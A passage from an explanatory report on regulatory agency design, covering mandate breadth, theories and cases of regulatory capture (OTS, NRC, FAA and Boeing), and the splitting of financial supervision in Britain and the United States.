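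Congress responded slowly at first. Medical Device Daily reported that every committee member present at a House hearing in January 2008 deplored the lack of funding, but nobody attended from the House subcommittee that controlled the FDA's budget. That June, Congress added $150 million in an emergency spending law. The annual appropriation rose from about $1.6 billion in 2007 to about $2.4 billion in 2010, a large increase, but short of the doubling within two years that Hutt had recommended. Congress also kept adding duties, including tobacco in 2009 and more frequent food inspections in 2011. In 2012 the Science Board considered setting up another panel to revisit some of the problems from 2007 (Gaffney, 2012, *Agency Deficiencies Focus of Newly Proposed Scientific Subcommittee*), which suggests that the extra money had not solved all of them, though scientific staff also take years to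 recruit and train.

### Expert rankings and legal priorities at the EPA

An agency can also have experts whose knowledge has little effect on its priorities. In the 1980s, EPA administrator Lee Thomas asked about 75 of the agency's managers and specialists to compare 31 environmental problems. Their report, *Unfinished Business* (1987), ranked the problems separately by four kinds of risk: cancer, other harm to health, damage to ecosystems, and economic or other losses such as damaged buildings. Much of the data was poor, so the rankings relied heavily on professional judgement.

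The EPA's priorities matched public concern better than they matched the experts' rankings. The experts ranked indoor radon, other indoor air pollution, global warming and the thinning ozone layer fairly high, but the EPA put little effort into them. It put a great deal into hazardous waste sites and leaking underground tanks, which the experts ranked lower. An important reason was that Congress had passed statutes that set up large hazardous waste programmes, with their own budgets and deadlines, but gave the agency little authority over indoor air.

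The mismatch does not prove that the priorities were wrong. The experts ranked the risks that remained under existing controls, so a problem might rank low because the EPA was already spending heavily on it. They also left out the cost of reducing each risk. People may reasonably object more to chemicals that a company dumped near their homes than to radon that seeps naturally from the ground.

Thomas's successor, William Reilly, asked the EPA's Science Advisory Board to review the work. In *Reducing Risk* (1990), the board's outside scientists urged the agency to concentrate on the best opportunities for reducing risk and to give ecosystems as much weight as human health. They ranked habitat destruction and climate change among the greatest ecological risks, and oil spills much lower. They also criticised the EPA's fragmented approach, which had grown out of separate laws for air, water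 and waste. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan proposed a law that would have required the agency to rank risks regularly, but Congress did not pass it.

The EPA could make these comparisons because it covered many subjects, whereas a waste agency would have had few specialists in radon or the ozone layer. But the EPA's specialists could not move money between statutory programmes. Gailmard and Patty's argument implies that scientists in such an agency have less reason to become experts in the risks its statutes neglect. The two reports do not test this, because they compared risks with effort and did not track what staff chose to learn.

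### The closing of the EPA's research office

The EPA did much of its scientific work in its Office of Research and Development, which was separate from the offices that write rules. The office's scientists studied subjects such as toxic chemicals, air pollution and drinking water. In March 2025, Democratic staff of the House Science Committee described a plan to abolish the office, which had about 1,540 positions. Under the plan, the EPA would have kept a quarter to a half of the office's employees, and as many as 1,155 people would have lost their jobs.

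On 18 July 2025 the EPA announced that it was closing the office and beginning layoffs. It said departures and reorganisation would cut the agency's total workforce by 23%, from 16,155 in January to 12,448, and save $748.8 million. These figures include employees with no role in research, so they do not measure the scientific loss.

Some of the work moved to the offices that write and enforce rules. In May the EPA had announced that it would add more than 130 scientific and technical staff to its chemical safety office, which had a backlog of more than 500 new chemicals and 12,000 pesticide reviews. It also planned to put more scientists in its air and water programmes. A new Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions, reporting to the administrator, would take on other research. Administrator Lee Zeldin argued that these changes would tie science more closely to the agency's rules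 and to states' needs.

This is a reasonable aim, because research that never reaches rule-writers is of limited use to a regulator. Scientists who move may also gain more influence over individual decisions, and Gailmard and Patty would expect that influence to encourage them to learn. But large layoffs make every remaining scientist's future less certain, and a chemical review with a legal deadline is much easier to measure than a ten-year study. The multitask model suggests that managers will tend to favour the reviews. The panel that examined the FDA in 2007 recommended the opposite arrangement for the agency's food scientists. Constant crises had depleted the food centres' research, so the panel wanted some scientists to work separately from crisis response.

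Closing the office did not reduce the EPA's legal need for research. The Clean Air Act still requires the agency to review its national limits on common air pollutants every five years, and scientists in the old office used to write the main assessments of the evidence. The EPA can move their databases and written methods to another office, but it is harder to keep enough people who know where the evidence is weak.

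### When breadth helps

Expertise in one field is sometimes useful in another. In 2007, cats and dogs in the United States began to die of kidney failure after eating pet food that contained melamine, an industrial chemical. Suppliers in China had added it to ingredients to make their protein content look higher. The FDA's veterinary centre received more than 18,000 phone calls about the contamination. Some of the tainted material had also gone into feed for pigs, chickens and fish, which made it a possible danger to people.

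The FDA's centre for human food led an agency-wide assessment of the risks from melamine and related chemicals, as the FDA Science Board recorded. FDA chemists also developed ways to detect melamine in feed ingredients and animal tissue. The following year, melamine in Chinese infant formula made about 300,000 children ill. The FDA could adapt its existing tests to formula and build on its earlier risk assessment, because contaminated pet food and contaminated formula required the same chemistry and toxicology.

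In the multitask model, the two tasks were complements. A single agency could easily share staff and results between them, although separate agencies can cooperate too, as the Department of Agriculture's work on the 2007 assessment shows. Breadth did not make up for a lack of staff, since the veterinary centre could spare only two employees to work full-time on pet food. Useful methods did not always spread through the FDA, and the panel had to recommend that the agency extend its improved methods for monitoring drug safety to medical devices, animal drugs and possibly food.

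## Mandate breadth and capture by industry

Specialists in a regulatory agency learn much of what they know from the firms they regulate. They need this contact to understand the industry well, but it may also lead them to serve the industry's interests. Since the 1950s, scholars have argued about which agencies are most at risk of this, and some think it is those that regulate a single industry.

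### What counts as capture

Capture is usually defined as policy being steered towards an industry and away from the public. Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, calls this a "20,000-foot" definition and asks scholars to be more rigorous. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, add that the shift must be consistent or repeated, and that the industry must have caused it intentionally.

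Suppose the imaginary Battery Fire Office drops a safety test after battery makers complain about it. The makers have captured the office only if they deliberately and repeatedly pushed it into decisions that left the public worse off. They may instead have shown that the test was failing safe batteries, in which case the office corrected a mistake, as a responsive regulator should. The office's engineers may have trained alongside the makers' engineers and think the test is pointless for the same professional reasons. Or the office may have no equipment for testing a new type of battery and had to accept the makers' data, which makes it easier to mislead but does not by itself mean it was captured.

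Shared outlook is the hardest of these to separate from capture. After the 2008 financial crisis, some critics said that officials at the US Federal Reserve had come to see the world as Wall Street did, which ProMarket describes as "cognitive capture". Carpenter and Moss accept that this can happen without regulators noticing, but they count it as capture only if firms set out to shape the regulators' outlook for private gain and the public lost as a result. By this definition, it would not be capture if bankers and regulators both believed the same mistaken economic theory, although that might do just as much damage.

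Close contact between regulators and industry can also help the public. Reiss (2012) points out that firms can warn regulators about the unintended effects of a rule, and argues that scholars should study when a close relationship works well instead of assuming it is harmful.

### Bernstein's life cycle and Stigler's market

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated American railways. Olney predicted that as the commission aged it would tend to take "the business and railroad view of things".

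The political scientist Marver Bernstein drew on this letter in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), which described a four-stage life cycle of regulatory commissions. During gestation, public anger about an industry builds, often for decades, until legislators create a commission. In its youth the commission is aggressive but inexperienced, and firms fight it in court. By maturity the public has lost interest, and commissioners rely on the industry for information and political support. In old age the commission mainly protects existing firms, until a scandal starts the cycle again.

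Carpenter and Moss note that Olney's letter is weak evidence for this account because it records only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected. Agencies also do not always decline with age. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled American air fares and routes since 1938, spent its last years dismantling those controls and closed in 1985. Weingast (1978) proposed a model that fits such cases better. In this model, producers dominate an agency while voters ignore its work, but politicians can revive it once voters start to reward them for doing so. Weingast used several agencies' budgets to compare this model with the life cycle account, but the results were tentative.

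The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that many agencies serve an industry from the start. As Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, he treated regulation as a product that politicians supply and firms buy with campaign money, jobs and help in winning votes. Firms can seek subsidies, limits on new competitors, restrictions on rival products, or fixed prices. They usually prefer limits on new competitors to subsidies, because newcomers can claim a share of a subsidy. Voters have little reason to follow such decisions, because each loses only a little.

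Stigler's own evidence was thin. He found that in the 1930s American states set stricter weight limits on trucks where railway journeys were short and trucks competed more directly with trains. He took this as a sign of the railways' influence. But states with long railway journeys may also have been sparsely populated, so that heavy trucks endangered fewer people. His claim that industry acquires regulation "as a rule" was also hard to reconcile with the deregulation of airlines and trucking soon afterwards, and with new environmental laws that industry opposed. Sam Peltzman later revised the theory so that politicians balance the demands of firms and consumers.

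If Bernstein is right, a one-industry agency may begin independent and later come under the industry's influence. But if Stigler is right, the industry may have asked for its own agency, in which case the narrow mandate is a result of its influence. So even if industries capture narrow agencies more often, that would not by itself show that a wider mandate prevents capture.

### A stricter test of proof

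Carpenter and Moss think that scholars and journalists diagnose capture too readily. They would require three things from anyone who makes the claim:

- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action and intent by the industry that plausibly caused a substantial part of the shift.

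A rule's benefits to large firms do not prove that industry has captured the regulator. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of the FDA's requirement that companies prove new drugs are safe and effective, which large companies can afford to meet more easily than small ones. But the rule may still protect patients.

Few cases, if any, clearly pass the test. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest, but that even there proof of the industry's role "remains elusive". The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition exceptionally demanding because people disagree about what the public interest is. Evidence of intent also tends to be in private emails and conversations. If an agency doesn't meet the test, that is only weak evidence that it is free of capture. Carpenter and Moss partly concede this when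 they accept that they may miss some cases.

They also distinguish capture by degree and direction. Under weak capture, the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, whereas under strong capture the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or replaced. Stigler worried mostly about firms that use rules to keep out competitors. In recent decades the more common complaint has been "corrosive capture", in which firms get regulators to weaken rules or stop enforcing them.

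### Is a one-industry regulator easier to capture?

Jonathan Macey argued in a 1992 article on agency design that a regulator of one industry is easier to capture than a regulator of many. The idea is also relevant to *Insulating Agencies*, in which Rachel Barkow (2010) looked for ways to protect agencies from one-sided political pressure. Macey's argument has several premises, and each is open to dispute.

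Capture begins when firms organise and consumers do not, because a favourable rule may be worth millions to each firm in an industry but cost each consumer very little. If an agency regulates only one industry, that industry's firms may be the only ones who follow its work closely. Officials who regulate railways, truckers and shipping companies will hear from firms that disagree with one another. But Carpenter and Moss suggest that businesses in different industries can unite around deregulation more easily than around barriers to entry, because lower compliance costs help nearly all of them. Regulating several industries therefore probably protects an agency better against favouring one of them than against being lax with all of them.

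Another premise is that a one-industry agency needs its industry to prosper. If the firms disappear or move to another regulator, the agency loses its purpose and perhaps its income. How much this matters depends on how the agency gets its money. Carrigan and Poole (2015), in *Structuring Regulators*, found little systematic evidence that industry fees cause capture. The Minerals Management Service even stood to collect more from some leases if it delayed production. If an agency relies on annual appropriations instead of fees, an industry with allies in Congress can threaten its budget.

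The argument also assumes that narrow specialists come to think like the firms they deal with, partly because they have few other places to work. But they may also be better at noticing when a firm misleads them. *Harnessing Industry Influence* (Tai, 2016) warns that insulating a regulator from industry can deprive it of useful information. A broad mandate also may not change which firms the specialists deal with. An FDA drug reviewer deals mainly with drug companies, even though the agency also regulates food and tobacco, so an industry might capture one division of a broad agency.

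When an agency regulates a single industry, that industry can concentrate on influencing who runs the agency, while many groups will contest the leadership of a broader agency. But a president who dislikes regulation in general can use control of a broad agency to weaken regulation in many industries at once. In 1981 Ronald Reagan appointed Michael Connolly, who was sympathetic to business, as general counsel of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against discrimination by employers in almost every industry. Carrigan and Poole report that the commission's lawsuits fell almost immediately and rose just as abruptly when Connolly left. The commission's broad clientele did not prevent this drop, though the drop is evidence of presidential control and does not prove capture by industry.

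The history of American regulation gives the argument some support. Bagley told a Senate committee that Congress passed economy-wide health, safety and environmental laws in the 1970s, and that it then became much harder to maintain that industry had acquired regulation for its own benefit. But these laws had different aims from the older controls on prices and routes, so the number of industries covered may not explain the difference.

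### Two regulators for the same firm

Governments can also make capture harder by giving several regulators power over the same firm. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) models regulators who might hide information about a firm in return for something of value from it.

A simplified example shows how separation can help. Suppose a power company has two secrets, either of which would lead the government to cut its prices. Keeping one secret hidden is worth $100 million to the company if the other also stays hidden, but only $60 million if the other comes out. A single official who investigates both knows when to demand a bribe of the full $100 million. If two officials investigate one secret each, neither knows what the other will report, so an official who wants to be sure that the company accepts can demand only $60 million. The government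 can then keep that official honest with a reward of just over $60 million instead of just over $100 million.

The result depends on officials making offers that the company will accept whatever its circumstances. If they risk larger demands that it might refuse, separation may not help. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen, 2011) sets out the broader idea that an interest group must pay more to capture several agencies than one. It also sets out the objection that each agency may do less work because it expects the others to catch problems.

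The protection also works only if the firm cannot choose its regulator. If a factory needs approval from both a fire office and a health office, its owners must influence both. If approval from either is enough, they can go to the more lenient one, and the two offices may relax their standards to attract business.

### The Office of Thrift Supervision

American banks could choose between regulators in this way before the 2008 crisis. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which Congress created in 1989, supervised savings associations, or "thrifts", lenders that specialise in home loans. The firms it supervised funded it through fees, and a lender that disliked it could apply to become a national bank under another federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency.

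The choice worked in the other direction too. In March 2007 Countrywide, one of the largest American mortgage lenders, left the Comptroller's office for the OTS. Countrywide executives later told the Washington Post that OTS officials had presented their agency as the less antagonistic regulator. Both agencies also declared that the lenders they supervised were exempt from state mortgage laws, which made a federal charter more attractive. Carpenter and Moss cite this as an example of how regulators can use the boundaries of their authority to weaken existing rules.

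Washington Mutual, the largest thrift, supplied between 12% and 15% of the OTS's revenue from 2003 to 2008, according to a 2010 review by two federal inspectors general. Senate investigators found that OTS examiners had recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the company over about five years, while their superiors relied on its promises to improve. The agency's director, John Reich, called the company's chief executive his "largest constituent" in an email. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insured the deposits, wanted a closer look in 2008, but its examiners partly depended on the OTS's cooperation, and OTS managers resisted its requests for access.

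Washington Mutual failed in September 2008 with $307 billion in assets, the largest bank failure in American history up to then. IndyMac, another thrift, had failed in July. An OTS regional director had let IndyMac count money it received in May as capital at the end of March, which made it look healthier than it was. Together the two held about nine tenths of the assets of all American banks that failed that year. The OTS also supervised the parent company of AIG, the insurer that the government had to rescue. Congress abolished the agency in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and it closed the following year.

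The case partly meets Carpenter and Moss's test. Sound lending was clearly in the public interest, officials repeatedly failed to enforce it, and at least one large firm went looking for a more lenient regulator. It is less clear how much firms' pressure contributed to the leniency. The OTS's leaders sincerely favoured deregulation, as did the president who appointed them, and many people expected house prices to keep rising. Thrifts also had to keep at least 65% of their assets in mortgages and similar loans, so a housing crash would have hurt them badly under any regulator.

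Regulators that oversaw a wider range of firms also performed poorly. *The Financial Services Industry's Misguided Quest to Undermine the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2011) quotes a Senate report that concluded that federal banking agencies in general "routinely sacrificed consumer protection". Agencies could therefore fail without a narrow clientele, but having one probably made the OTS's position worse, because losing one company would have cost the agency about an eighth of its income.

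### Nuclear safety without promotion

A separate claim is that a regulator becomes easier to capture if it also has to promote the industry. This claim concerns the breadth of the regulator's goals, since an agency can lose the goal of promotion and keep the same clientele.

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress divided it in 1974. Its managers had reason to worry about research that might alarm the public. In the mid-1960s, experts working for the commission updated an earlier estimate of the damage from a severe reactor accident and found that the damage could be much worse. The commission did not release the work until 1973.

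The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety regulation in January 1975. Congress had given it different goals from the old commission's, but many of the old staff moved to the NRC and kept their habits. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found signs that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC's work.

The accident led the NRC to impose many new requirements. In later decades the industry complained mainly that reviews were slow and expensive, which one would hardly expect if it had captured the agency. The NRC also regulated essentially one industry and collected most of its budget from that industry in fees, so its strictness counts against the simplest version of Macey's argument.

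The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not always resist the industry. In late 2001, NRC staff wanted to close the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for an inspection, but managers let it run for several more weeks. Workers then found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the owner's financial losses had strongly influenced the delay.

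Congress has since moved the mission partway back. In the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, it told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would be efficient and not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. The new statement, announced in January 2025, still begins with public health and safety but also refers to "enabling" the deployment of nuclear technology. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to rewrite its rules and to decide on new reactor applications within 18 months.

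A regulator can weigh the benefits of nuclear power without promoting the industry. An agency that ignores those benefits may block a safe reactor and leave a more polluting coal plant running. But meeting deadlines is easier to measure than preventing rare accidents, so the multitask model predicts pressure on the quality of reviews even if no company lobbies for weaker ones. Reactors take years to build, so any effect on safety will take longer still to appear.

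### The FAA and Boeing

Until 1996, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a duty to promote the American aviation industry as well as regulate its safety. In May of that year a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing 110 people, and critics argued that the FAA had been too protective of the airline. That October Congress removed the promotional duty and made safety the agency's highest priority. But the legislators who negotiated the final text said they did not expect the FAA's organisation or functions to change, and mainly wanted to address a public perception that the two duties conflicted.

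The FAA continued its decades-old practice of delegating much of its certification work to manufacturers, because it could not afford enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. In 2009 Boeing itself began selecting the employees who would act on the FAA's behalf. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general.

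Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, but important FAA officials did not know about the change.

A House committee reported in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much and that its managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents who did work for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure. These findings suggest at least weak capture. But Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A company can deceive an agency that isn't serving its interests, so this part of the failure is better evidence that the FAA depended on Boeing for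 information than that it was captured.

The FAA case is a poor test of what would happen if a government actually stopped promoting an industry through its regulator, because Congress changed the statute but expected the agency's work to stay the same. Congress also kept pressing the FAA to delegate more, including in a law passed a few weeks before the first crash. The goal of promoting the industry therefore continued to influence the agency through Congress.

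The FAA also had a much narrower clientele in practice than its mandate suggests. It regulates airlines, airports, pilots and repair shops, but the officials who certified large passenger jets worked mainly with Boeing, the only American company that makes them. The agency's other clients did little to balance Boeing's influence.

### Which kind of breadth matters?

Regulating several industries can reduce the risk of capture if the same officials deal with firms whose interests conflict. It helps less if each industry has its own division, or if one company supplies a large share of the agency's income or information. It may not help at all if firms can leave for a more lenient regulator. Removing an agency's goal of promoting an industry gives officials one less reason to favour its firms, but it does not give them independent evidence or protect them from a legislature that still wants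 the industry to grow.

Covering more harms does not by itself make an agency deal with more companies. If the Battery Fire Office starts to study toxic fumes as well as fires, it still deals with the same battery makers. An AI institute that adds research on bias to its work on cyberattacks will also still rely on the same few companies for access to models. New subjects may bring in new outside observers, such as doctors or civil rights groups, who can object if officials favour the companies. But those observers will need published findings, and the companies may prefer to keep them private.

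## Splitting a mandate: financial supervisors before and after 2008

The agencies that supervised Countrywide and Washington Mutual had to keep lenders solvent and make sure those lenders treated borrowers fairly. After the 2008 crisis, Britain and the United States each moved part of this work into separate agencies. Their experience helps show what a split can fix and what new problems it creates.

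### Two kinds of supervision

Prudential supervisors try to stop firms from failing. They check whether a bank has enough capital to absorb losses and enough cash to repay depositors. Conduct supervisors check whether firms treat customers fairly, for example by explaining charges honestly and selling people products they can use.

The two aims can conflict, as they did over payment protection insurance in Britain. These policies covered a borrower's repayments after illness or redundancy, but banks sold many to people who could never have claimed. A prudential supervisor reading a bank's accounts in 2004 would have seen a very profitable product. Banks later paid more than £38 billion in compensation, so the mis-selling eventually weakened their finances too.

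In 1995 Michael Taylor, a former Bank of England official, proposed splitting British financial regulation between two agencies, one to protect the stability of the financial system and one to protect consumers. He called the design "Twin Peaks". The two jobs require different skills and habits. Prudential supervisors are often accountants and economists who settle problems quietly, because publicity can start a run on a bank. Conduct supervisors rely more on lawyers and investigators, and they publicise penalties to deter other firms. Separate agencies also make it easier for legislators to see which job has been neglected.

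The main argument for a single regulator is that both kinds of supervisor study the same firms. A bank that cheats customers may be doing so because it is short of money, and staff who work together can spot the connection more easily. A single regulator can also weigh the benefit of compensating customers against the risk of bankrupting the bank. Firms also save money by dealing with one set of officials.

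### The Financial Services Authority

In May 1997 Britain's new Labour government announced that it would take banking supervision away from the Bank of England and merge it with investment regulation under a single regulator. The resulting Financial Services Authority (FSA) eventually absorbed about ten bodies, including the regulators of building societies, insurers, fund managers and securities firms. It gained its full statutory powers in December 2001, then began regulating mortgage sales in 2004 and general insurance sales in 2005.

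The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 gave the FSA four objectives: to maintain confidence in the financial system, improve public understanding of it, protect consumers and reduce financial crime. None was explicitly about keeping individual banks solvent, although the objectives on confidence and consumer protection implied it. The FSA also had to consider Britain's competitive position. In 2005 the prime minister, Tony Blair, complained that respectable companies saw the FSA as a serious obstacle to business.

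Northern Rock, the country's fifth-largest mortgage lender, tested the FSA two years later. The bank had grown quickly by borrowing from other financial institutions instead of relying mainly on deposits. When that lending dried up in August 2007, it had to ask the Bank of England for emergency support. News of the request started the first run on a British bank in more than a century, and the government nationalised Northern Rock in February 2008.

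The FSA asked its internal auditors to examine its supervision of Northern Rock between January 2005 and August 2007. Early in 2006, an FSA panel had decided that the bank needed only the lightest supervision and extended the gap between major risk reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*. Pollock (2008) noted in *FSA's many failings* that the auditors could not fully establish what had happened before that decision. *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms* reported that supervisors had kept no record of some key meetings.

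The auditors identified four main failings. Supervisors had not pressed the bank's managers about the weaknesses in its business model as markets changed, and the supervisors' own managers had not checked their work properly. Too few people were assigned to the bank, and the FSA had not made full use of the information it already held. In response, the FSA planned to add 100 supervisory staff, bringing the total to more than 600, and to set up a specialist group for the banks whose failure would do the most damage (Walsh, the Guardian, 2008).

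None of these findings shows that the FSA neglected the bank because it was busy protecting consumers. An agency with only a prudential mandate could also have kept poor records and assigned too few people. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, admitted that the supervision had been unacceptable but said it was "impossible to judge" whether better supervision would have changed the outcome (Langton, 2008, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*).

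### The Turner Review and the 2013 split

The Turner Review, which FSA chairman Adair Turner published in March 2009, offered better evidence that the mix of duties mattered. Turner concluded that the FSA had, in hindsight, given too much weight to conduct and too little to prudential supervision. The multitask model would predict roughly this if customer complaints are easier to observe than a slowly growing risk of failure. But the FSA had also been slow to stop the mis-selling of payment protection insurance, so its attention to conduct did not guarantee good results there.

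Turner blamed ideas at least as much as structure. The FSA had assumed that markets mostly correct themselves and that a bank's own managers were best placed to judge its risks. Politicians had also pressed it to be less intrusive. A separate prudential regulator with the same beliefs, under the same political pressure, might well have made the same mistakes.

The review also described how nobody took charge of risks that built up across the whole financial system, because the FSA watched individual firms and the Bank of England concentrated on inflation. In 2004, the Treasury, the Bank and the FSA had already found that they were poorly prepared to deal with a failing bank, but they did not make preparing for one a priority, according to *The nationalisation of Northern Rock*, a report by Parliament's spending watchdog, the NAO.

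The Conservative-led government that took office in 2010 decided to break up the FSA, which Turner had not recommended. The change took effect on 1 April 2013. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, took over supervising the soundness of banks, insurers and large investment firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) became responsible for conduct across the industry. A new committee at the Bank watches for risks to the whole system.

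The "Twin Peaks" model does not fully separate prudential and conduct supervision, because the FCA is also the prudential supervisor for thousands of smaller firms that the PRA does not cover. The law requires the two bodies to coordinate, and the PRA can stop the FCA from taking a step that might threaten financial stability. This power settles some conflicts between the two goals, but it does so in favor of prudential concerns.

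The effect of the split is hard to isolate because Britain also introduced stricter capital rules and new powers to deal with failing banks. Evidence from other countries is mixed. Australia had separated the two jobs in 1998, and none of its major banks failed in 2008, but its economy was also unusually strong. The Netherlands had a similar division, but its government still had to rescue several large financial groups.

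### The FCA's growing list of duties

The FCA began with a narrower mandate than the FSA's, but it has gained duties ever since. Most of them require it to regulate new kinds of firm.

| Year | Addition | Kind of breadth |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Consumer lenders and debt collectors, previously the job of the Office of Fair Trading | Clientele |
| 2015 | Powers to enforce competition law in finance | Functions |
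| 2019 | Claims management companies | Clientele |
| 2020 | Anti-money-laundering checks on crypto firms | Clientele |
| 2022 | Sellers of prepaid funeral plans | Clientele |
| 2023 | An objective to support competitiveness and growth | Goals |
| 2024 | Protecting people's access to cash | Subjects |
| 2026 | "Buy now, pay later" lenders such as Klarna | Clientele |

The 2023 objective is the most important of these changes because it requires regulators to help the industry they restrain. A 2023 act requires both the FCA and the PRA to support the international competitiveness and long-term growth of the British economy, and of financial services in particular. The objective is secondary, so they must pursue it only as far as they reasonably can while advancing their main objectives. It is therefore weaker than the old Atomic Energy Commission's duty to promote atomic energy, but officials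 still must decide how much risk to consumers to accept for the sake of growth.

The House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee studied the objective's first two years, and its report *Growing pains* (2025) warned that "the regulatory pendulum has swung too far towards elimination of all risk". The head of the insurance broker Marsh McLennan had told the committee that regulation cost the firm at least six times as much in Britain as in its next most expensive country. That figure is one company's estimate and doesn't account for any harm the regulation prevented.

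In its reply, published by the UK Parliament, the FCA asked the government and Parliament to discuss openly how much risk they wanted in the system. In a Lords debate in March 2026, a member of the committee predicted that regulators would still be blamed if serious risks materialised, and said ministers should be clearer about what they would accept. The FCA had good reason to ask, because an agency that expects more blame for a scandal than credit for growth will tend to be cautious whatever its statute says.

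By July 2026 the FCA could list many measures it had taken to support growth, including new rules for company listings and a platform for trading private companies' shares (Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee publishes FCA and PRA correspondence* (2026)). The list shows that the objective changed the agency's work. It is much harder to establish whether the objective has raised growth, because many other things affect the economy.

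The FCA also has many smaller legal duties to "have regard" to particular considerations, which officials must take into account but need not act on. In June 2026 the FCA counted about 90 such duties and told MPs that together they form a "complex, fragmented and inefficient framework" that can slow decisions, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from the FCA to the Treasury on follow-up to Financial Inclusion* (2026). Parliament had added them one at a time over more than 25 years without ranking them.

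Peers have described this as mission creep and accepted part of the blame. In the same March debate, the committee member said that "we keep putting an ever-growing list of objectives" on the regulators and admitted supporting some of them (Parallel Parliament, *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective (FSR Committee Report) Debate*, 2026). Most of the growth, though, came from imposed duties and open changes to the mandate, which are not mission creep in the strict sense. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' complaints against firms, is a better example of creep. Its decisions on individual complaints have sometimes set minimum standards for a whole industry, which the government says makes it a "quasi-regulator".

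The government's Financial Services and Markets Bill would curb the ombudsman but give the FCA several more jobs. The FCA would absorb most of the work of the Payment Systems Regulator, a plan ministers announced in March 2025. It would also check whether professional firms, such as law and accountancy firms, follow anti-money-laundering rules, and write rules to replace large parts of the Consumer Credit Act 1974. Investment minister Lord Stockwood defended the payments merger as a cure for fragmentation in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 contributions to the Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] 2026-27* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Leave MoU Unchanged as Planned PSR Consolidation Awaits Primary Legislation* (2026) explained that some payment firms currently deal with three regulators, which is a particular burden for small ones.

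The money laundering work is a larger step, because 22 professional bodies now do it. In Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] Debate*, one peer warned that moving so many functions to the FCA would solve nothing unless the FCA improved. Some evidence supports this concern. The investment firm London Capital & Finance collapsed in 2019, owing about £237 million to more than 11,000 people, and an independent inquiry found that the FCA had failed to supervise it effectively. FCA staff had concentrated on the part of the firm's business that fell within their formal remit and paid too little attention to the rest.

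The bill would also lighten the FCA's procedural duties. Officials would apply eight general principles when writing a long-term strategy and would no longer have to consider them in every decision. The Lords committee objected that this would effectively end an important form of accountability to Parliament, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Financial Services Regulation Committee publishes letter* (2026). The bill had reached the Commons by late November 2026 but was not yet law. If it passes in its current form, the FCA will supervise considerably more firms while recording fewer considerations in each decision.

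### The Federal Reserve's unused power

In the United States, the Federal Reserve, or Fed, sets interest rates and supervises many banks. In the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994, Congress also told it to prohibit mortgage practices that it found unfair or deceptive. The Fed hardly used this power, which covered every lender, including the independent mortgage companies that no federal bank regulator examined.

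For years the Fed preferred narrower measures. The act set special protections for very expensive loans, and in 2001 the Fed extended these to somewhat cheaper ones. Lenders adjusted their terms to stay below the new threshold. Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later found that the protections covered only about 1% of subprime loans, the riskier mortgages for people with poor credit. Around 2000, Fed governor Edward Gramlich had suggested sending examiners into banks' consumer lending companies. Chairman Alan Greenspan opposed the idea, partly because he doubted examiners would find much fraud and worried about reducing credit for poorer borrowers.

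The Fed finally used the broad power in July 2008, when it issued a rule requiring lenders to check that borrowers could afford higher-priced mortgages. By then the subprime market had collapsed, and the rule did not take effect until October 2009.

The delay fits the multitask model, because inflation and bank failures are much more visible than unfair loan terms, and bad mortgages made lenders look profitable while house prices rose. But the Fed's leaders also believed that strict rules would do more harm than good, and it is difficult to say which cause mattered more. A separate consumer agency would have had fewer competing tasks, but a president could have appointed a leader who shared Greenspan's views.

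At a March 2010 House hearing described by Carrigan, Congress debated how much responsibility to take away from the Fed. Fed chairman Ben Bernanke and former chairman Paul Volcker argued that supervising banks gave the Fed information it needed to set interest rates and act as an emergency lender. Critics replied that the Fed had failed to control large banks and might even set interest rates to protect struggling ones and hide its own mistakes. In the Dodd-Frank Act that July, Congress left bank supervision with the Fed and created a vice chair to give the job more prominence. It moved consumer protection from the Fed and several other agencies to a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB).

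This choice was consistent with the arguments about coordination. Setting interest rates and supervising banks draw on much of the same information, whereas writing a rule on misleading mortgage advertisements has little to do with either.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

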